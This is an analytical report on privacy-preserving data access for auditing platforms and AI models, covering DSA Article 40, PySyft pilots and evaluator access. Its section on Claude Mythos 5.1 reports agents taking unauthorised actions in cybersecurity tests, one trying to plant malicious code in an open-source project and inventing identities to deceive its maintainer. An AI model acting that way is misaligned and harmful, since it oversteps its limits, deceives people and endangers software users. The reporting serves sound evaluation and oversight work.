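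### Data access under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers data. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explains the two routes that Article 40 of the Act provides. Researchers can ask a platform directly for data already public on its site. For non-public data, which could include recommendation logs like those in the 2023 pilots, they must apply to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator. The second route opened on 29 October 2025.

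To become a "vetted researcher", an applicant must:

- belong to a research institution;
- be independent of commercial interests and disclose the project's funding;
- show that the data will be secure and that the project needs them;
- study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or the platform's measures against them;
- publish the results free of charge.

The coordinator in the country where the platform is based decides, normally within 80 working days. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and how the researcher will use them. The platform can ask for changes or mediation, but the coordinator has the final say on changes and can decline mediation.

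These rules leave room for access through software like PySyft. The coordinator can have the platform send the data to the researcher or require a secure processing environment, run by the platform or a third party, where the data must stay. Commercial concerns do not automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify tighter security. A platform that objects on grounds of trade secrecy would therefore have to argue about the method of access.

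The approval process at Dailymotion would fit the law less well. Its staff could reject any query, whereas under Article 40 the regulator decides what access a researcher gets. A platform that could veto each query could block much of the access the regulator had granted. The Centre also says platforms should not restrict researchers' choice of analytical tools unless the coordinator's conditions allow it.

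Article 40 could also supply data that the Christchurch pilots lacked. During the consultation, researchers asked for records of the platforms' A/B tests, in which some users receive a different version of a feature, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. With these records, researchers could separate an algorithm's influence from its users' tastes, which they could not do with the logs at LinkedIn and Dailymotion. But researchers have to guess what non-public data exist, because the catalogues that platforms must publish are still superficial. They also need a separate application for each platform, which would slow any study of how extremist content moves between services.

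The route to non-public data produced almost nothing in its first year. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns wrote in notes from 16 September that regulators had not yet approved any. The law firm Matheson reported in its briefing *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that the Irish regulator, which oversees most of the large platforms, had not yet used its power to request data.

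One experienced team applied for TikTok data and received a rejection in February 2026. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) reports that the application failed on five of seven criteria. The regulator found that the team had not:

- proved its status as vetted researchers;
- said enough about its independence from commercial interests;
- shown that it met the security and confidentiality requirements;
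- justified the data and the time period it wanted;
- explained how it would publish results without compromising data protection.

PySyft could plausibly have helped with the third and the last of these, because the team would never have held the records and could have published only approved totals. It could not have helped with the other three.

Access to public data is further along but depends heavily on the platform. Bruns reported on his blog, snurb.info, in March 2026 that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the Act. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines how the decision treats researchers' access.

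On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated Reddit as a very large platform and OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Both have until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties that follow from designation. Researchers might then apply for logs of ChatGPT's prompts and responses, the kind of data OpenMined used in its 2023 tutorial. It is unclear how far such a request could reach beyond ChatGPT's search functions, because the Commission designated it as a search engine.

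### Government bodies

The national statistical offices of the United States, Canada and Italy have been testing PySyft since at least early 2024 to compare records across borders without exchanging them. According to OpenMined's *Bridging Borders, Protecting Privacy*, each office installed PySyft on its own cloud system and connected to the others through a gateway run by a United Nations laboratory for privacy technology. Canada and Italy matched records in February 2024, and Canada and the United States did so in May. The program compared names, dates of birth and addresses, and returned only the number of matches, which was 813 in the second run.

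The data that OpenMined calls "census records" were synthetic. The offices used synthetic data to build confidence before trying private data, according to the US Census Bureau's abstract, *A New Model for International Privacy Preserving Data Sharing*. The runs showed that the three systems could connect and that the offices' staff could approve a joint program. The figure of 813 can't be used to judge accuracy, because OpenMined doesn't say how many of the records should have matched.

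The Census Bureau planned to use synthetic data modelled on real records in a second phase in 2025, and real records in a third and final phase. Neither account reports a result from these phases. On its page about the United Nations laboratory, OpenMined also invites statistical offices to join a separate pilot that would train a model across borders.

CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing and standards, signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two organisations will study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, data or test questions must stay confidential. They plan to use PySyft, and the findings will inform voluntary standards. NIST's examples of what to measure are effects on the workforce and productivity, not dangerous capabilities. The agreement could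 matter a good deal if CAISI recommends the method to companies, but NIST has not yet reported any evaluations under it.

OpenMined's August 2026 announcement mentions no use by UK AISI after the 2024 rehearsal, and none by Singapore's institute apart from the Gemini evaluation.

### AI companies

Trask and colleagues write in their Gemini report that the method's success depends on whether organisations trust it with their own assets. So far only one AI company, Google, has done so, with a small model that was already on sale. Neither Google nor OpenMined appears to have announced another run since. Anthropic has studied enclave design and took part in the rehearsal, but has not reported using PySyft to test one of its own models.

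Companies have shown more interest in admitting outside evaluators. By September 2026, several leading AI companies had committed to giving them access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). OpenAI announced its first group of embedded assessors in November. This approach covers more than a sealed test and doesn't require the company to rebuild its software to run in an enclave.

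It also requires much more trust in the evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes an assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The paper also argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence cannot stop a company from using future access to pressure its current evaluators. An enclave would not remove that pressure, because AVERI needed Google's consent for the Gemini test and would need it again for the next one.

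### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the generally available Claude Fable 5.1, but it lets vetted users do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Fable blocks. The decision caused concern in the British government, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. Ticong reports no explanation from Anthropic, and neither side said the relationship had ended.

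Concern about the secrets that PySyft protects was probably not the obstacle. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. UK AISI had also tested the previous model, Mythos 5. An evaluator can run many tests through an API without holding the weights. Nothing suggests that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about keeping the institute's questions secret.

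A restriction on foreign access is a more likely reason, since only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Such a restriction is meant to control who can use the model's abilities, and hiding its weights would not achieve that. But this explanation is incomplete, because Mythos 5 was also restricted to selected US organisations and UK AISI still tested it.

Anthropic may instead have been worried about containment. Weeks before the release, UK AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs. In one case an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to win over its maintainer. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the developer's cyber safeguards. Anthropic then paused some outside cybersecurity tests. Any machine without an outgoing connection could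 have prevented such actions, whether or not it was an enclave.

Whatever the reason was, better privacy software would not have helped UK AISI unless Anthropic had first agreed to the test.

### Why uptake has been slow

Engineering explains more of the delay at AI companies than at platforms. Beers and Toner expected that the largest models would need "significant engineering work", and the Gemini pilot used a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. LinkedIn and Dailymotion had already installed the software, loaded their data and learned the procedure by the end of 2023, so a second round should have taken less work than the first, but neither company appears to have run one.

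Some of the work recurs. The problems OpenMined lists from its pilots include organisations updating the software at different times, and organisations with conflicting security requirements needing to share infrastructure. Review probably takes more work. OpenMined acknowledges on its product page that researchers have to wait for reviews and that staff have to spend time on them. If 40 researchers each submitted five programs a month, and each program took half an hour to check, the company would need 100 hours of skilled work a month. In the most secure setting, employees read every line. Legal agreements add to the work, and were among the main burdens of the Gemini pilot.

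Companies may also hesitate to depend on a small nonprofit. OpenMined credits Coefficient Giving's multi-year support with taking its secure evaluation work from early prototypes to the Gemini pilot, and it still asks readers for donations. A company planning to use PySyft for a decade would have to consider what happens when a grant ends. The open-source licence reduces this risk because anyone can maintain the code, but OpenMined's staff have taken part in every major pilot. OpenMined's earlier backers included Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta, which outsiders might want to audit. That funding is a separate concern, although it may have made those companies more willing to try the software.

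The most convincing explanation for the platforms' limited uptake is that they have no duty to grant access. An audit takes staff time and may embarrass the company, and a company that refuses one usually loses little. This would explain why LinkedIn and Dailymotion stopped after a pilot that the participants considered a success.

Two cases suggest that a duty would not be enough. The statistical offices have a mandate to make their data widely available and have no competitors, but they still planned two rounds of tests on synthetic data before using real records. In the EU, the largest platforms already have a duty, but by mid-September 2026, almost a year after the route to non-public data opened, regulators had rejected at least one application and approved none. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) attributes the difficulties to a combination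 of legal, technical and organisational barriers.

### Proposed remedies

OpenMined proposes to reduce the burden of review by automating part of it. An owner could approve certain kinds of query in advance and let differential privacy limit what the answers reveal. This would suit simple counts from large logs, such as LinkedIn's. It would be less useful for questions that involve trade secrets, which differential privacy does not protect.

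Beers and Toner argue that policymakers should now focus on researchers' legal position. They point to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US bill announced in 2021, which would require social media companies to share internal information with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. Europe's experience suggests that such a law would also need to give the vetting body enough staff and clear criteria. More recent proposals in Congress concern AI companies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), three would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones, but none had become law.

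Beers and Toner also support a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions when they test a system without the company's permission. It might cover cases like Facebook's action against the Ad Observatory. Researchers could check a PySyft audit against their own test accounts without risking a ban, but they would not gain access to internal logs.
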